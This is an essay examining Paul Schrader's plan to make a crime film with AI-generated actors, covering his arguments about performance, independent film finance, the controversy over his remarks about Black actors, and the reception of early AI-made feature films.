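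An actor can also disagree with the writer. The philosopher Berys Gaut argued in "Film Authorship and Collaboration" (1997) that actors are among a film's authors, and used *Do the Right Thing* as an example. Spike Lee, who wrote and directed it, thought of the pizzeria owner Sal as a racist, but Danny Aiello, who played him, did not. Gaut thinks Sal is a richer character because both opinions ended up on the screen. An actor playing the drug dealer in *Three Guns at Dawn* might insist that the man loves his brothers, and the film could benefit from that kind of disagreement, which a video model wouldn't provide.

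Schrader has a precedent for wanting less from actors in Robert Bresson, one of three directors he wrote about in a 1972 book. The interview in BFI's *The Gospel of Paul Schrader* covers what the magazine calls his "Bressonian roots". Bresson called his performers "models". He mostly hired amateurs and had them repeat their lines until they spoke without expression. If a great director could treat people as faces and voices to arrange, using a generated face looks like a small further step.

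But Bresson wanted something from his models that he couldn't invent. He wrote that what mattered was what they hid from him, and above all what they did not suspect was in them. He was trying to get rid of acting so that the person would show through. An AI actor has no person to reveal, so Bresson's approach supports Schrader's argument for control but not his argument for doing without people.

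### Sculpting a face

Animation supports the third premise better. An animator decides when Woody's eyebrow goes up and how far, without having to film anyone. So an animator can build a performance directly, and Schrader is right that an actor's body isn't essential to it.

However, a person using a video model has much less control than an animator. A novelist can make a man slightly frightened by adding one word, but in tests by Wang, Shi and colleagues, even the best model usually missed that kind of difference. For now, Schrader's word "sculpt" overstates what he could do by prompting. Prompting is more like holding auditions. Of his premises, this is the one most likely to become more accurate as the technology improves.

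He could also present the auditions as an advantage, because the takes will contain looks and pauses he never asked for, and one of them might surprise him as De Niro's line did. That would answer the complaint that AI actors can add nothing to a script. But this differs from the argument he gave Vanity Fair, because the filmmaker would be discovering the reaction rather than sculpting it. The surprises would also depend heavily on human actors, whose performances presumably make up a large part of the footage that video models learn from.

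Calling AI "just a tool" is accurate if Schrader makes all the acting choices himself, in which case he has taken over the actors' job, as an animator does. If the model makes most of those choices, the phrase understates its role. Ganz, in *'Taxi Driver' scribe Paul Schrader has 'perfect script' for AI feature film*, took Schrader to mean that AI was not a replacement for people, but less than a year later Schrader announced a film in which it would replace the leading actors.

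Schrader's argument establishes that a filmmaker can put a readable emotion on a face without hiring anyone to feel it or pretend to. But he would need examples to show that the result will be as good as an actor's performance.

### The keynote at AI on the Lot

Schrader gave a keynote on May 28, 2026, at AI on the Lot, a conference for filmmakers and technology companies in Los Angeles. It was the fourth such conference, and attendance had almost doubled in a year, according to Kay (2026) in *Hollywood experts weigh up opportunities and threats at AI conference*. *Filmmaker Paul Schrader lets loose in zesty keynote at AI conference*, the fullest account of the speech, reports a crowd of more than 2,400 and places the stage on the Amazon MGM lot in Culver City. Fellow writers and artists had attacked him online for agreeing to speak, and he told the audience, "It was as if I shot the family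 dog."

TheWrap's *Hollywood's AI Appetite Has Sped Up* describes a session at the conference in which the filmmaker Jon Erwin explained how AI could generate backgrounds almost instantly on large screens while human actors performed in front of them. Schrader wanted to go further. According to Geo News (2026), he said the breakthrough would be "an AI protagonist, not a hybrid", in a film that made money. Albert Cheng, the head of AI at Amazon MGM Studios, was sceptical, and Schrader said of him, "I think he's just afraid."

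Cheng may well be afraid, but he could still be right. He runs AI for a studio that would save a lot of money if Schrader were right, so his doubts deserve more weight than an outsider's. Schrader's test is whether a film with an AI protagonist makes a profit. That would show that audiences accept AI actors, but the film could succeed because of its story or novelty even if the performances were fairly wooden.

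### "Second-rate Schrader"

Much of the keynote was about a writing experiment in which Schrader asked ChatGPT for a screenplay idea in his own style. It produced a treatment, or prose outline, called "The Collection Agency". In one account of the speech, the hero is a lonely former anti-pornography crusader who now collects debts and falls apart after becoming obsessed with a younger woman who performs on a webcam. Geo News describes him as a Catholic collector of medical debts with a secret. Both descriptions could fit the same man, who resembles the main characters in most of Schrader's films.

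Schrader read parts of it aloud, amused and a little alarmed. "In a matter of a minute, it had read everything I've ever written," he said. ChatGPT probably didn't read all his work in that minute, and it didn't need to in order to imitate him. Chatbots are trained on an enormous amount of text long before anyone types a request, and that text very likely included some of his scripts, along with decades of reviews and interviews. Some versions can also search the web while they answer.

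Schrader said that if he sent the treatment out, people would call it "second-rate Schrader", and they would be right. He expected it to be first-rate soon, and thought it was already first-rate *NCIS*, the television crime series. He also said ChatGPT took seconds to develop an idea, while he takes four to six months. But he spends those months testing ideas and discarding the ones that fail, so the fair comparison would be with a ChatGPT idea that had survived the same testing.

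Schrader used AI to imitate his own writing, a kind of imitation that screenwriters had worried about for some time. August (2023), who was on the Writers Guild's negotiating committee, called it the "Nora Ephron Problem" in *My history with AI*: somebody could feed Ephron's screenplays into a system and get a "new" script in her voice. The guild wanted contract language to protect writers from that.

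### Ten ideas and a parked car

He went further in the experiment he described to the Guardian in November. According to Singh, Schrader asked an AI for ten ideas for a Paul Schrader film. He thought five were good and three were as good as any he might have come up with himself. He picked one, and the AI divided it into three acts and then more than 40 scenes. Then he asked for the opening scene.

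The stage direction began with a house at night and a BMW parked outside. It mentioned a break in the clouds, so the reader knew exactly how the moon lit the car. A stage direction has to give the director, the cinematographer and the designer the same picture in as few words as possible, and Schrader recognised that this one ended about where he would have ended it. "I got scared. I walked away from the table," he said.

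Schrader's judgment deserves to be taken seriously, since few people are better qualified to judge a Schrader stage direction. But he was the only judge, and he knew where the pages came from. A fairer test would mix the AI's ideas with some of his own unused ones and ask producers who know his work to rate them without being told which were which. In January 2025 he called every idea good, but by late 2026 he called only half of them good, although the models had improved greatly in between. He may have been reading more carefully.

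Singh compares the BMW with the taxi in *Taxi Driver*. Both are serviceable pieces of screenwriting, but Schrader can explain where the taxi came from. He wrote that film in his twenties, after a period of living in his car and hardly speaking to anyone. This history helps explain how he came up with an idea that was not yet typical of his work. Viewers don't need to know it to find the taxi lonely, and a scene's origin doesn't determine whether it is good.

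The alarming part of the scene has no people in it, which is odd for an argument about actors. It describes a house, a car and some clouds, so it tests prose rather than acting.

### His evidence about acting

All of these trials concern writing. Schrader has offered far less about performance, and most of it involves real actors. The Gere picture was a still image of a real actor. At the keynote Schrader also described an AI-assisted project in which he could change scenes, shots and the actors' appearance almost instantly. "You didn't have to call the actors back," he said, which implies that the project used real actors. Changing how they look afterwards would save money on reshoots, but the performances would still be largely theirs.

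Geo News reports that Schrader was reworking an old script with generative tools, which may be the same project. He has not released any footage from it, or shown one of his AI actors doing something difficult, such as listening to a lie and half believing it.

Schrader could reply that the writing trials are also evidence about acting, because if words and faces are two ways of expressing the same reaction, software that has mastered one will probably master the other. This relies on the idea that actors only translate, which is the weakest part of his argument. The tools are also at different stages. ChatGPT can sustain a plot over 40 scenes, while video models still have trouble carrying an emotion across a few shots. It is reasonable to expect video to improve as text did, but we can't predict when from the quality of a stage direction.

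### Combining and creating

Schrader also said in the keynote, "AI does not create — it combines." He explained that AI has to get an idea from where it already exists. This is hard to reconcile with his forecast of first-rate Schrader and his January 2025 post, which called ChatGPT's ideas original.

One of the replies to that post had made much the same point. Movieguide's *This Director Advocates for AI in Hollywood* quotes Christian Becker, a television producer, who wrote that "there first has to BE a Paul Schrader" before ChatGPT can imitate him. Becker worried that young writers would stop working to find a voice, leaving no new voices to imitate. By May 2026, Schrader had accepted Becker's first point, that AI needs an original to imitate.

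His two statements can be reconciled. By the time ChatGPT existed, Schrader had been making films about lonely men for nearly fifty years, and the BFI interview discusses a "*Taxi Driver* template". Making another good film of that type takes a lot of skill, but not necessarily a new idea. So AI could match the Schrader of 2026 by combining existing ideas, but still be unable to do what he did in the 1970s, when there was no template. He half concedes that artists combine things too, which complicates this distinction. *Taxi Driver* itself owes something to Bresson and to John Ford's *The Searchers*. Schrader's answer was that "you still have to come up with something", but he didn't explain how to tell whether someone has done so.

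The German director Werner Herzog makes a similar distinction but is much more cheerful about it. In The A.V. Club's *Werner Herzog invites AI "filmmakers" to fail* (2026), he welcomes AI as a replacement for people who are into "nothing but repeating, repeating, repeating".

If Schrader is right about combining, AI actors should do best in familiar parts. A corrupt cop and a drug dealer are among the most familiar, and a video model has probably learned from many examples of both. *Three Guns at Dawn* is therefore a sensible first attempt, but success with it would be little evidence of how AI would handle roles like Travis Bickle, where the actor had to find something nobody had seen before.

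### Fascination and fear

Schrader has been frightened of AI for about as long as he has been experimenting with it. In January 2025, the same week that ChatGPT (which he calls "Alex Indigo") stunned him, he posted about rewatching *Her*, Spike Jonze's film about a man who falls in love with an AI voice assistant. He loved it and found it "deeply creepy", according to The Independent's *Taxi Driver writer Paul Schrader asked ChatGPT for film ideas*. About a year later, he told his Facebook followers about his AI girlfriend, which had eventually "terminated" the conversation.

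In October 2025 Schrader called AI just a tool. The following May he told the conference that artists were "barely keeping a step ahead of the monster". He said that art and technology had always developed together, from Greek statues to synthesizers, but that this time felt different. He may have been tailoring his remarks to two audiences, since Vanity Fair had asked him about using AI in his own work and the conference audience wanted to hear about the future. The experiments could also have changed his mind, since a program probably feels less like a tool when it starts writing in your voice.

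Schrader told the conference that he didn't have much to fear, because he could ride into the sunset on "the broken horse called movies", but that younger filmmakers would have to find another way. BFI traces the line about the horse to 2006, when he was 60 and thought he had perhaps ten years of films left. He is still making them twenty years later, which is a reason to be careful with his forecasts.

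His comparison with Kasparov is also less bleak than he intended. Computers have beaten the best human players for decades, yet people still play chess and pay to watch others play. They watch because they care who wins, and some filmgoers may similarly care who is acting. But studios can choose AI actors if they cost less than human ones, while a chess tournament can bar computers.

By November Schrader was more afraid of AI, but he still planned to make the film. LiFO's headline quoted him as saying, in translation, "I am opening a monster's cage", and a caption described him as surrendering to the AI he fears. His fear and his plan are consistent if he believes that somebody will make films with AI actors whatever he does, because he then loses nothing by going first and learns what AI actors can do. If people can still keep AI actors out of most films, his decision to make a film with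 them is harder to excuse.

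## Why he gave up on human actors: film finance and the dispute over race

Schrader gave two explanations, days apart in September 2026, for making *Three Guns at Dawn* without human actors. At Venice he told The Playlist that he had sent the script out and that no Black actor wanted to be in a film with "no good Black people." The project "sort of died," he said. "But then AI came along, and I didn't need Black actors."

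After a backlash, Schrader gave the magazine MovieMaker a different account, which Giacomazzo summarises. He said he and Antoine Fuqua, then the producer, could have found Black actors, but not ones famous enough to raise the money. "We couldn't find three BANKABLE Black actors to sign on," he wrote. He then changed the brothers to white men, but "still couldn't find three BANKABLE actors." AI actors, he added, "need not be bankable."

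Both accounts could be true. If Schrader and Fuqua approached only stars, and all of them disliked the parts, then "no Black actors" was a careless way of saying "none of the few we asked." But Schrader couldn't get three white stars for the white version of the script either, which casts doubt on what he said at Venice, since they had no reason to worry about how the film portrayed Black people. Something other than race was probably putting actors off, such as the parts, the pay or the writing.

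Donaldson (2026), in *Paul Schrader's AI Love Takes a Very Gross Turn*, suspects that the script is bad, or that people avoid Schrader for other reasons. It seems unlikely that people are avoiding him, since Liam Hemsworth, Sam Worthington and Cara Delevingne have all signed up for his film *Non Compos Mentis*. The script may be bad, but hardly anyone outside the project has read it, and no actor appears to have said publicly that he turned it down.

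It is also unclear whether the AI brothers will be Black or white. Film Stories quotes Schrader as saying he "originally" wrote them as Black. If they are still white, "I didn't need Black actors" may only mean that the film no longer has Black leads. If he has changed them back, he will be generating Black men after Black actors declined to play them. Most of his critics assumed he will, and much of the dispute about race depends on whether he does.

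### How a star's name pays for a film

"Bankable" is almost literal. When a studio or streaming service pays for a film, it covers the whole budget. The producer of an independent film has to assemble the money from several places before shooting starts, and a large part often comes from pre-sales, which are sales of the distribution rights before the film exists. They usually work like this:

1. The producer attaches a director and lead actors to the script, and a sales agent offers the package to distributors, country by country, at markets such as the one at Cannes.
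2. A distributor in Germany, say, signs a contract for the German rights. It promises a fixed sum, called a minimum guarantee, which it owes however badly the film does. It pays a small deposit and the rest when it receives the finished film.
3. The producer can't pay a crew with money due in 18 months, so he borrows against the contracts. A bank lends somewhat less than their total value, and the distributors later repay the bank directly.
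4. The distributors owe the balance only if the producer delivers the film. So the bank also wants a completion guarantee, in which a specialist company promises, for a fee, to get the film finished or repay the loan.

The German distributor has to name a price before anyone can watch the film. It can read the script, but scripts are hard to judge and the film may turn out quite differently. It knows much more about the lead actor. It can look up how his last five films did in Germany, and his face on a poster will help sell tickets and, later, television rights. A star doesn't guarantee a hit, but he makes a very bad result less likely, which matters most to a distributor promising a minimum payment.

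The contract therefore often names the lead actors. If one of them leaves and the producer replaces him with someone the distributor hasn't approved, the distributor may be free to withdraw, and the bank loses part of its security. But stars often won't commit until the money is in place, so a producer can spend years trying to get both sides to agree at the same time.

### A worked example

Suppose *Three Guns at Dawn* would cost $7 million to make conventionally, before paying the three leads. Bankable actors want $1 million each and unknown actors $100,000 each. A tax credit provides $2 million, private investors will put in up to $2.4 million, and a bank will lend 80% of whatever distributors guarantee. Distributors guarantee $7 million for a film with three bankable leads and $1.5 million for one with three unknowns. Suppose also that AI brothers cost nothing to generate and attract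 the same guarantees as unknowns, and that a fully generated film costs $1 million. That is a high estimate, because the footage might cost well under a tenth of that, but the film would still need editing, music, lawyers and staff. These figures are invented, though their proportions are plausible.

| $ million | Three stars | Three unknown actors | AI brothers, the rest filmed | Every frame generated |
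|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | 10.0 | 7.3 | 7.0 | 1.0 |
| Distributors' guarantees | 7.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Bank loan | 5.6 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Tax credit | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Private investors | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 1.0 |
| Shortfall | 0 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 0 |

The producer can pay for only the most expensive version with human actors. Replacing the stars with unknowns saves $2.7 million but reduces the loan by $4.4 million. Losing even one star could prevent the film from being made. If two stars and one unknown brought in guarantees of $4.5 million, the producer would be $1.1 million short.

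The third column is a problem for Schrader's explanation. If he generates only the brothers and films everything else, he still has to find $7 million, and an unknown AI actor is no better as security than an unknown human one. A film with AI actors can do without a bankable star only if the whole film is cheap, but a cheap film with human actors can do without one too. Schrader showed this with *The Canyons* (2013), which he made with Lindsay Lohan for about $250,000, partly through crowdfunding.

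His difficulty with stars explains why he couldn't make an expensive version of the film, but not why he isn't making a cheap one with three unknown actors. He could answer that $1 million buys far more on screen with a video model than with a camera crew, including car chases and a whole neighbourhood at night. That is a decent argument, but it is more about crews and locations than actors. He is probably also avoiding actors because the technology fascinates him, which he told MovieMaker was his main reason for making the film.

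A cheap film also has no promises from distributors, so its investors lose all their money if nobody buys the finished film. They could lose it on the version with stars too, but they would at least know before shooting began that distributors in several countries wanted the film.

*Bitcoin*, an AI-assisted thriller on sale at Cannes in May 2026, shows that cutting costs doesn't automatically remove the need for well-known names. Ryan Kavanaugh's company is producing the film, which is directed by Doug Liman and stars Casey Affleck, Gal Gadot, Isla Fisher and Pete Davidson. According to Screen Daily, Kavanaugh said that AI had cut the budget from $150 million to $70 million, of which $40 million was "below the line," meaning for crew, sets, equipment and effects. That would leave about $30 million, or 43% of the budget, for the writer, director, producers and main cast. The sales agent sold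 the film in a few countries, but several buyers thought the price was high and, despite the four well-known actors, wanted to see the film before making an offer. *Bitcoin* is a much bigger film than Schrader's, though, and the buyers may have objected only to the price.

### Why three stars, and why so few were Black

Schrader needed to cast three leads of roughly equal importance, which is harder than finding one star and surrounding him with good character actors. He had tried it before with *Blue Collar*, whose stars, Richard Pryor, Harvey Keitel and Yaphet Kotto, fought with one another for much of the shoot.

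Suppose there are five acceptable actors for each brother, and each actor has a one in five chance of saying yes. The chance of filling any one part is about 67%, and the chance of filling all three is about 30%. With only three acceptable actors per part, the chance of filling all three parts drops to about 12%. A modest drop in the number of actors whom distributors consider bankable therefore makes the film much less likely to be made.

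That number is probably lower for Black actors because distributors assumed for decades that films with Black leads sell badly abroad. They bought fewer of these films and spent less on promoting them, so the actors had weaker sales records, which seemed to confirm the assumption. On a programme carried by KNPR (2025), a public radio station in Nevada, one speaker recalled Taraji P. Henson's publicity tour for *The Color Purple* in 2023. Henson had an Oscar nomination and could carry certain films, but she was still struggling to do as well financially as some of her peers. An actor's pay is different from her pre-sale value, but it depends heavily on what buyers will offer for her name.

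Schrader presented the MovieMaker account as a correction, implying that the problem had been money and not race. The two are hard to separate, because buyers' old assumptions about Black actors help determine who counts as bankable. But he also failed with white stars, when he presumably had more names to choose from, which suggests that race was not the whole explanation.

Pre-sales may not have been the obstacle in 2023 either. If Netflix bought the script, as Schrader said, it could have paid for the whole film without pre-sales to foreign distributors. It might still have insisted on three stars, because famous actors attract viewers to streaming services too. Fuqua's departure also hurt the project, since his name helps to sell a film. Donaldson says Fuqua left because Schrader decided to go all in on AI, but Schrader's account, as relayed by The A.V. Club, suggests that Fuqua left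 first. If Donaldson is right about the order, Schrader lost one of his best assets for raising money because of the AI plan.

### "The new Clint Eastwood"

In May, Schrader had expected AI actors to sell tickets. In his keynote at AI on the Lot, he dismissed AI monsters and spectacle as special effects "on steroids," according to Hayes in *Paul Schrader Predicts AI-Generated Protagonists Will Become Box Office Stars*. He saw the commercial future in AI protagonists and said filmmakers would be able to create "the new Clint Eastwood" with a written prompt. He expected audiences to pay to care about such a character and then to "want the next one," according to *Filmmaker Paul Schrader lets loose in zesty keynote at AI conference*. Supplying the next one would be easy, he thought, because the actor "works for nothing and he works 24 hours a day."

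In May, Schrader's case for an AI actor was that people would pay to see the actor, while in September it was that the actor didn't need to draw an audience. Both can be true if they describe different stages of a career. Eastwood was a television actor with little drawing power in films when Sergio Leone cast him in *A Fistful of Dollars* (1964), partly because Leone couldn't afford anyone bigger. The film was cheap enough not to need a star, and it made Eastwood a star. Schrader could hope that his film will do the same for one of its three brothers.

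The September claim holds only if the film is cheap and something else sells it. *Three Guns at Dawn* has Schrader's name and the novelty of being an early AI feature by the writer of *Taxi Driver*. That should get it plenty of attention, but other directors couldn't count on the same advantage once AI crime films became common.

The May forecast requires much more. Audiences would have to follow a face from one role to another, as they do with a star but not with a popular character. Woody sells *Toy Story* films, but nobody would finance a courtroom drama because he was in it. Eastwood sold westerns, police thrillers and comedies. An AI star would have to look and sound the same in each film while clearly playing somebody new, and viewers would have to want to see him again.

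Someone would also have to control the use of an AI star's face. If anyone could generate him, he would soon be in thousands of films, and distributors would have no reason to pay extra for any one of them. But a company that controlled him would charge other producers as much as his name was worth. Only the company could use him for free, so a director in Schrader's position would again be looking for stars he could afford.

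If audiences ever follow an AI actor from film to film, lenders will probably accept him before critics do. He would be excellent security for a loan because he couldn't fall ill, grow old, demand script changes or leave for a better offer. Sarah Pidgeon and Caleb Landry Jones both dropped out of the announced cast of *Non Compos Mentis* in 2026, which would have worried a bank lending against that film.

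Music offers a hint that AI performers can win a following, though the films that already exist are the test of whether AI actors will. Songs by Solomon Ray, an AI gospel singer created by Christopher Jermaine Townsend, reached number one on iTunes, according to a headline by Giacomazzo. This is limited evidence for film, because a song lasts about three minutes and many listeners don't know what the singer looks like. Even some filmmakers who work with AI don't want AI stars. *AI Filmmakers Say Humans Need to Be Involved in Productions* (Loving, 2026) describes an industry conference in the autumn where the proposal was "We Should Unplug Tilly Norwood." The director Eliza McNitt said there that AI tools helped her communicate with her crew, a much more modest use than creating a film star.

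### The exchange with Boots Riley

Boots Riley, who directed *Sorry to Bother You* and *I Love Boosters*, called Schrader's statement about Black actors "a f*cking lie." He had been arguing with famous directors about AI for months. In June he attacked Martin Scorsese, who directed *Taxi Driver* from Schrader's script, for advising Black Forest Labs. According to TheWrap's *Boots Riley Dresses Down Martin Scorsese for Endorsing AI Company*, he also complained that a trillion dollars of spending on generative AI hadn't changed film yet.

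Riley was disputing the idea that Black actors won't play criminals. His own film *I Love Boosters*, about a crew of women in the San Francisco Bay Area who steal from luxury fashion shops, was a counterexample. Schrader replied that Riley's "fun-loving shoplifters" were not comparable to a corrupt cop, a drug lord and a serial sexual predator.

He was right about that comparison. The women sell the clothes cheaply to people who can't afford the shop price, and Riley says he wants his art to "instigate class struggle" (Michigan Public, 2026). Riley wrote his thieves for the audience to cheer, while Schrader's brothers spend their film trying to kill each other.

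*Training Day*, which Fuqua directed, would have been a better example for Riley. Denzel Washington won an Oscar for playing a corrupt cop in it. The film's hero is white, and hardly any of its Black characters are admirable, so it is close to what Schrader said no Black actor would accept. Washington later played a drug lord in *American Gangster*. The third brother is harder to cast, but stars of any race might hesitate to play a serial sex offender.

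What Schrader told The Playlist was false as a general statement about Black actors. Gizmodo found it hard to believe that nobody looking for work would take a part in a film by Schrader and Fuqua, and The A.V. Club said much the same. Schrader conceded the point when he told MovieMaker that he could have found Black performers. This doesn't prove that he lied, because a lie requires intent. He may have been generalizing from a few refusals by stars, which would be in character.

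### The power to refuse a part

Several critics were less concerned with whether the story was true than with his turn to AI. Donaldson thought it "nasty" to send out a script, have Black actors turn it down, and then "erase their autonomy in favour of AI." *Director Turns To AI After Black Actors Refuse Film*, a Black Information Network report in the Chicago Defender, describes similar criticism that he was using AI to get around actors' concerns about the portrayal. Film Stories asked why he hadn't considered whether something in the script was off-putting, and worried that filmmakers would use AI to tell stories about a group that its own members wouldn't want to tell.

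These complaints add up to a more general argument:

- A director who needs a person to play a part needs that person's agreement.
- Actors sometimes refuse parts that would make people like them look bad, and enough refusals force the director to change the script or drop it.
- This gives a group some influence over how films portray it, even when none of its members is writing, directing or paying.
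- AI actors can't refuse, so a director who uses them can ignore that influence, and the groups with the least power elsewhere in the film business lose the most.

Actors sometimes refuse parts for this reason. Early in his career, Sidney Poitier was offered the role of a janitor who does nothing after criminals murder his daughter. He said he turned it down, although he badly needed the money, because he couldn't respect a father who didn't fight back. Refusing was one of the few ways an actor who rarely got to choose the writer or director could affect what audiences saw. *Black Fire*, a conversation between Riley and the director Charles Burnett in A Rabbit's Foot, opens with the claim that Black artists' control of their own image has been a foundation of their work from the beginning.

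D. W. Griffith didn't need a Black actor's consent to his portrayal of the main Black villains in *The Birth of a Nation* (1915), because he used white actors in blackface. Blackface later became disgraceful, and directors who wanted a Black character on screen had to persuade a Black actor to play him. If the brothers in Schrader's film are Black, AI would let him avoid that requirement.

But the critics' two complaints conflict. If Gizmodo and The A.V. Club are right that plenty of actors would have taken the parts, refusal was not much of an obstacle to the portrayal. Gizmodo points out that the Daily Wire, a conservative media company, finds people to play the crude stereotypes in its films. Donaldson doubts that actors refused because the parts were villains, but also objects that Schrader overrode their refusal.

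Film finance mostly resolves this. An unknown actor who refuses a part can be replaced, but when a bankable actor refuses, the film can lose several million dollars in guarantees. So only the few Black actors whose names producers need to raise money have anything like a veto. If Schrader makes his film for $1 million, those stars lose their veto whether he casts AI actors or three unknowns from a local theatre as the brothers, although the unknowns would have read the script and agreed to it.

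### Villains, novels and cartoons

Schrader's best defence is that writers are entitled to create villains. Everyone is guilty in many noir stories, and nobody asks whether a film about three wicked white brothers is fair to white people. Requiring every film to include a good Black character would also be bad for Black actors. Sidney Poitier spent much of his career playing men so decent that they hardly seemed to have desires, and later actors fought to play more flawed characters.

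That is a good reason to let Schrader write the script, but his critics could accept it and still object. He has always been free to write what he likes, but actors could refuse to perform it, and until now a director who met with refusals had to consider whether the actors were right. Donaldson thinks they might have been. She argues that actors would have been eager to play Schrader's villains if he had made them as layered as his usual troubled men.

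He could also point out that novelists don't need anyone's consent. He has already compared making an AI performance to a novelist describing a character's reaction. In 1967 the white novelist William Styron published *The Confessions of Nat Turner*, told in the voice of the man who led a slave rebellion in Virginia in 1831. The novel won a Pulitzer Prize in 1968, and that same year ten Black writers published a book attacking Styron's portrait of Turner. Readers could read both books and make up their own minds. Few people would want novelists to have to ask permission first. If criticism after publication is enough for a novel, it could be enough for an AI film.

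Animation is a closer comparison, but its history is less helpful to Schrader. Animators don't need a drawing's consent, and American studios produced grotesque caricatures of Black people for decades. Protest and changing taste eventually stopped most of this, but it took a very long time. Animation has since developed its own custom about consent. In 2020 several white actors gave up voicing characters of colour, including Mike Henry, who had played Cleveland Brown in *Family Guy*. Human voice actors could provide a similar check on how Schrader's brothers are written, since they would have to read the lines first.

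An AI actor also differs from a drawing or a paragraph because a video model learns from footage of real people, very likely including many Black actors. Some of those actors could end up contributing, without being asked, to a part they would have turned down. Their contribution would be tiny and impossible to trace, so it may be too strong to say that their "consent" is missing. But the use of their footage still weakens the comparison with a novelist, who works from memory and imagination and has at most watched those actors.

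Three refusals also don't settle whether the portrayal is fair, and neither would an acceptance. Each actor speaks only for himself and may have turned down the part because of the hours or the director. Still, if several experienced Black actors told Schrader that the brothers were thin or insulting, that would be worth knowing before he spent a year generating them. The only reason he has reported for their refusals is the lack of good characters.

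Schrader had a better answer to this problem in 2023, when he was worried about accusations of "cultural appropriation" and suggested bringing in a Black co-director, as World of Reel (2023) reported. A co-director with real authority could argue with him about every scene, which is more influence than any actor gets by saying no. The site found his suggestion ridiculous. An AI film can have a co-director as easily as any other film, but Schrader has not announced one.

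## Films already made with AI actors and how audiences responded

In October 2025, Schrader told Vanity Fair, "I think we're only two years away from the first AI feature," according to JoBlo's *Paul Schrader thinks we're two years away from the first AI-made feature*. By early December 2026, the public had been able to see several. Critics were mostly unimpressed, and the only film with reported ticket sales earned far less in its first four days than it cost to make.

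### What counts as an AI feature

Schrader didn't define "AI feature", and at least five films claim to be the first of some kind. A fair test has three parts:

- The film is feature-length. The Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences, which awards the Oscars, draws the line at 40 minutes.
- Members of the public can watch it, whether in a cinema, at a festival or online.
- A model generated the main performances, or at least the faces and movements in them.

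Many films that people call AI films don't count as films with AI actors. EBU's *The Last Screenwriter* (2025) describes a feature that the Swiss director Peter Luisi made with human actors from a script written entirely by ChatGPT. Doug Liman also used human actors in *Bitcoin*, which he shot under the title *Killing Satoshi*. According to the newsletter Generative AI Art, he filmed 107 actors in a converted car showroom and used AI to generate everything around them. *First major film made with AI imagery opens in cinemas* (2026) mentions a younger Val Kilmer in *As Deep as the Grave*, but he is a digital replica of a real actor.

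The earliest claim that a film made in 2026 passes the test is for *Brainstare*. On January 26, Dikenga Films announced in a press release, *AI-Generated Feature Films Have Arrived* (2026), that the film was complete, generated entirely with AI and available online. A press release is weak evidence. *Strings*, a 74-minute drama about four sisters in the American South before the Civil War, is better documented. Its director, Hooroo Jackson, released it on February 28, and at least one outside critic reviewed it.

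Filmmakers took about five months, over a year and a half less than Schrader predicted. If animation counts, his forecast was already out of date when he made it, because Jackson had released an AI-animated feature, *DreadClub: Vampire's Verdict*, in 2024. Schrader may have meant a film shown in ordinary cinemas, but that also came earlier than he predicted, in October 2026. None of these films is known to have passed the harder test he set at AI on the Lot in May, which was to make money with an AI protagonist.

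Four films have the fullest production records.

| Film | Reported cost | People | Time | Voices | Shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Dreams of Violets* | About $2,000 | Two brothers led it | Two to three months | Largely the director's, altered with AI | Tribeca Festival, June 2026 |
| *Hell Grind* | Under $500,000 | 15 | 14 days | Apparently AI | Industry screenings in Cannes, May 2026 |
| *Sanxingdui: Future Past* | $1.5 million | Nearly 100 | Over two years | AI | Chinese cinemas, October 2026 |
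| *Gods Don't Give Gifts* | – | About 31 | One year | Human actors | A Los Angeles cinema, December 2026 |

The first two, like *Strings*, are meant to have realistic human characters, and *Sanxingdui* seems to be too. The makers of *Gods Don't Give Gifts* call it animation.

### Realistic human characters

PRUnderground's *The first completely AI photoreal live-action passing feature film* (2026), the announcement for *Strings*, says the film's performances are indistinguishable from those of real actors. Reviewron's *Strings Review* gave the film three stars out of five and called it fascinating but imperfect, which was more favorable than most reviews of AI films. Jackson could easily test his claim by showing strangers a mix of clips from *Strings* and from films with human actors and asking which were which, but he doesn't appear to have published such a test.

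Ash and Pooya Koosha, brothers who had to leave Iran after making music there, set *Dreams of Violets* in Tehran during the protests of January 2026. In Rotten Tomatoes' *Dreams of Violets Creators on How Their AI-Generated Film Was Made*, Ash Koosha says nobody could have filmed the story in Iran without risking arrest. He wrote and planned the film like a conventional one and generated the images with AI models including Kling. He also says that after making 30 minutes of the film, he went back and changed about 15 minutes of scenes, which he could not have done with famous actors.

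In an announcement carried by Morningstar, the brothers called the film "indistinguishable" from an independent film with human actors, but critics at Tribeca could easily tell the difference. TheWrap's critic found the characters stiff, their expressions generic and the dialogue muddy, but thought the dreamlike images sometimes suited a film about trauma. The A.V. Club's *We watched Tribeca's AI snuff film so you don't have to* lists walls that move, hands that go wrong, and characters who change places between shots.

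The A.V. Club's critic also thought it was indecent to generate imaginary executions from footage of real ones, an objection that better software wouldn't resolve. Jane Rosenthal, Tribeca's co-founder, had tried to answer it before the screening by telling the audience that this was "an artist finding a way to bear witness," according to Prof G Media.

The budget may explain some of the mistakes. Spending $2,000 on a 75-minute film comes to about 44 cents per finished second. At Google's standard price for Veo 3.1, that would pay for roughly one attempt at each shot. Koosha used other tools, some of them his own, and probably got more attempts than that, but he can't have discarded much footage. For their next film, the brothers have licensed ten real people's faces and voices in return for a share of the profit. Those characters will be digital replicas, so the people they are based on can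 negotiate over the use of their likenesses.

*Hell Grind* had far more money for retakes. It is a fantasy about four thieves who open a portal to the underworld. Higgsfield, an American AI video company, made it to advertise its platform. The company used ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 along with its own models, according to Love Horror's *‘Hell Grind’ Unveils First Fully AI-Generated Fantasy Trailer*. Creative Bloq's *The future is one person making a whole film* says a team in Kazakhstan made it and that $400,000 of the budget went to computing.

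The best figures on how much footage an AI film wastes come from Higgsfield. According to JoBlo, Higgsfield says the first 25-minute episode took 16,181 video generations to get 253 shots. That is about 64 attempts per shot, with shots averaging just under six seconds. At that rate, a film of 900 six-second shots would need 57,600 clips and cost about $138,000 at the standard Veo price, eight times the estimate based on eight attempts per shot.

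The 14 days are harder to believe. If the whole 80-minute film used clips at the same rate, the 15 people would each have had to get through about 250 clips a day. That leaves a couple of minutes per clip to write a prompt, watch the result and decide whether the performance is good. Higgsfield may have counted only the days spent generating clips, or other software may have rejected the obvious failures.

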